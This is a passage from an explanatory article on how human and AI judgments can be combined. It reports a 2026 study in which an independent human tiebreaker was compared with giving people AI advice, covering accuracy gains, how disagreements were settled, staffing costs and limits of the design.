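The first term covers cases in which both people are right, and the second covers cases in which only one person is right and the AI agrees with that person. If each person and the AI are right 80% of the time (*h* = *a* = 0.8), the combined accuracy is 0.64 + 0.256 = 0.896, higher than any of the three alone. If each person is right only 55% of the time and the AI 90%, the combined accuracy is about 0.75, far below the AI's own.

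Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested the method on ten existing datasets with nearly 42,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. For each case, the researchers combined the AI's answer with those of each possible pair of people who had judged it without advice. They compared the accuracy of these combined answers with that of people who had received the AI's advice.

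The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.5 points (95% credible interval 3.7 to 5.3). It also did better than 11 of 16 versions of advice that came with explanations, about as well as two and worse than three. All three losses came from a task on fake hotel reviews, in which people alone were right only 51% of the time.

People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases, and the two methods resolved these disagreements very differently.

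| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Person who saw the advice | Independent tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|
| Sided with the AI when it was right | 34% | 71% |
| Sided against the AI when it was wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly stuck to their first answer, which protected them from wrong advice but also kept them from getting much of the benefit of right advice. Requiring people to decide before they see the advice may therefore leave them too attached to their own answer. The low figure of 47% suggests that people tend to get the same cases wrong as the AI, so the errors were not independent and the formula is too optimistic.

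The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people who saw the advice and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. An organisation that wants more right answers might accept that, but one that employs overseers mainly to catch the AI's mistakes would be worse off.

The tree may also have been no more accurate on average than the AI. In 100 typical cases, the AI was right in about 21 disagreements and wrong in 13, so always following it would have produced eight more right answers than the first person alone. The tiebreakers gained about 15 right answers and lost about seven, which is the same net gain. These are rounded averages across very different datasets, and the tree will beat the AI in some of them. The tree may still be preferable where the law or the public requires a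 human decision.

Using a tiebreaker also requires more staff, since one was needed in between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Part of the gain may come from consulting a second person, because the comparison was with one person who saw the advice. A fairer test would give both methods the same hours of human work. Pairing people with a tiebreaker who was poor at the task also led to slightly worse performance than giving them the advice.

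Other evidence supports combining independent judgments. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, in which mixed groups of people and AI models did better than either alone because they tended to make different errors. People and AI can also divide up the work, but only three experiments in the meta-analysis tried this. In one, by Hemmer and colleagues, a model classified the images it was more confident about and left the rest to people. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. In another, people who edited an AI's summaries produced worse ones than people who wrote their own.

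The researchers recombined answers that people in the ten datasets had given for other purposes, so nobody worked as a tiebreaker or knew that anyone disagreed. In a hospital, a second doctor would know that a case was disputed and might look harder or guess which answer came from the AI. The first doctor might also take less care, knowing that the AI would judge the same case. A trial with working staff would have to measure both effects, along with the extra time.
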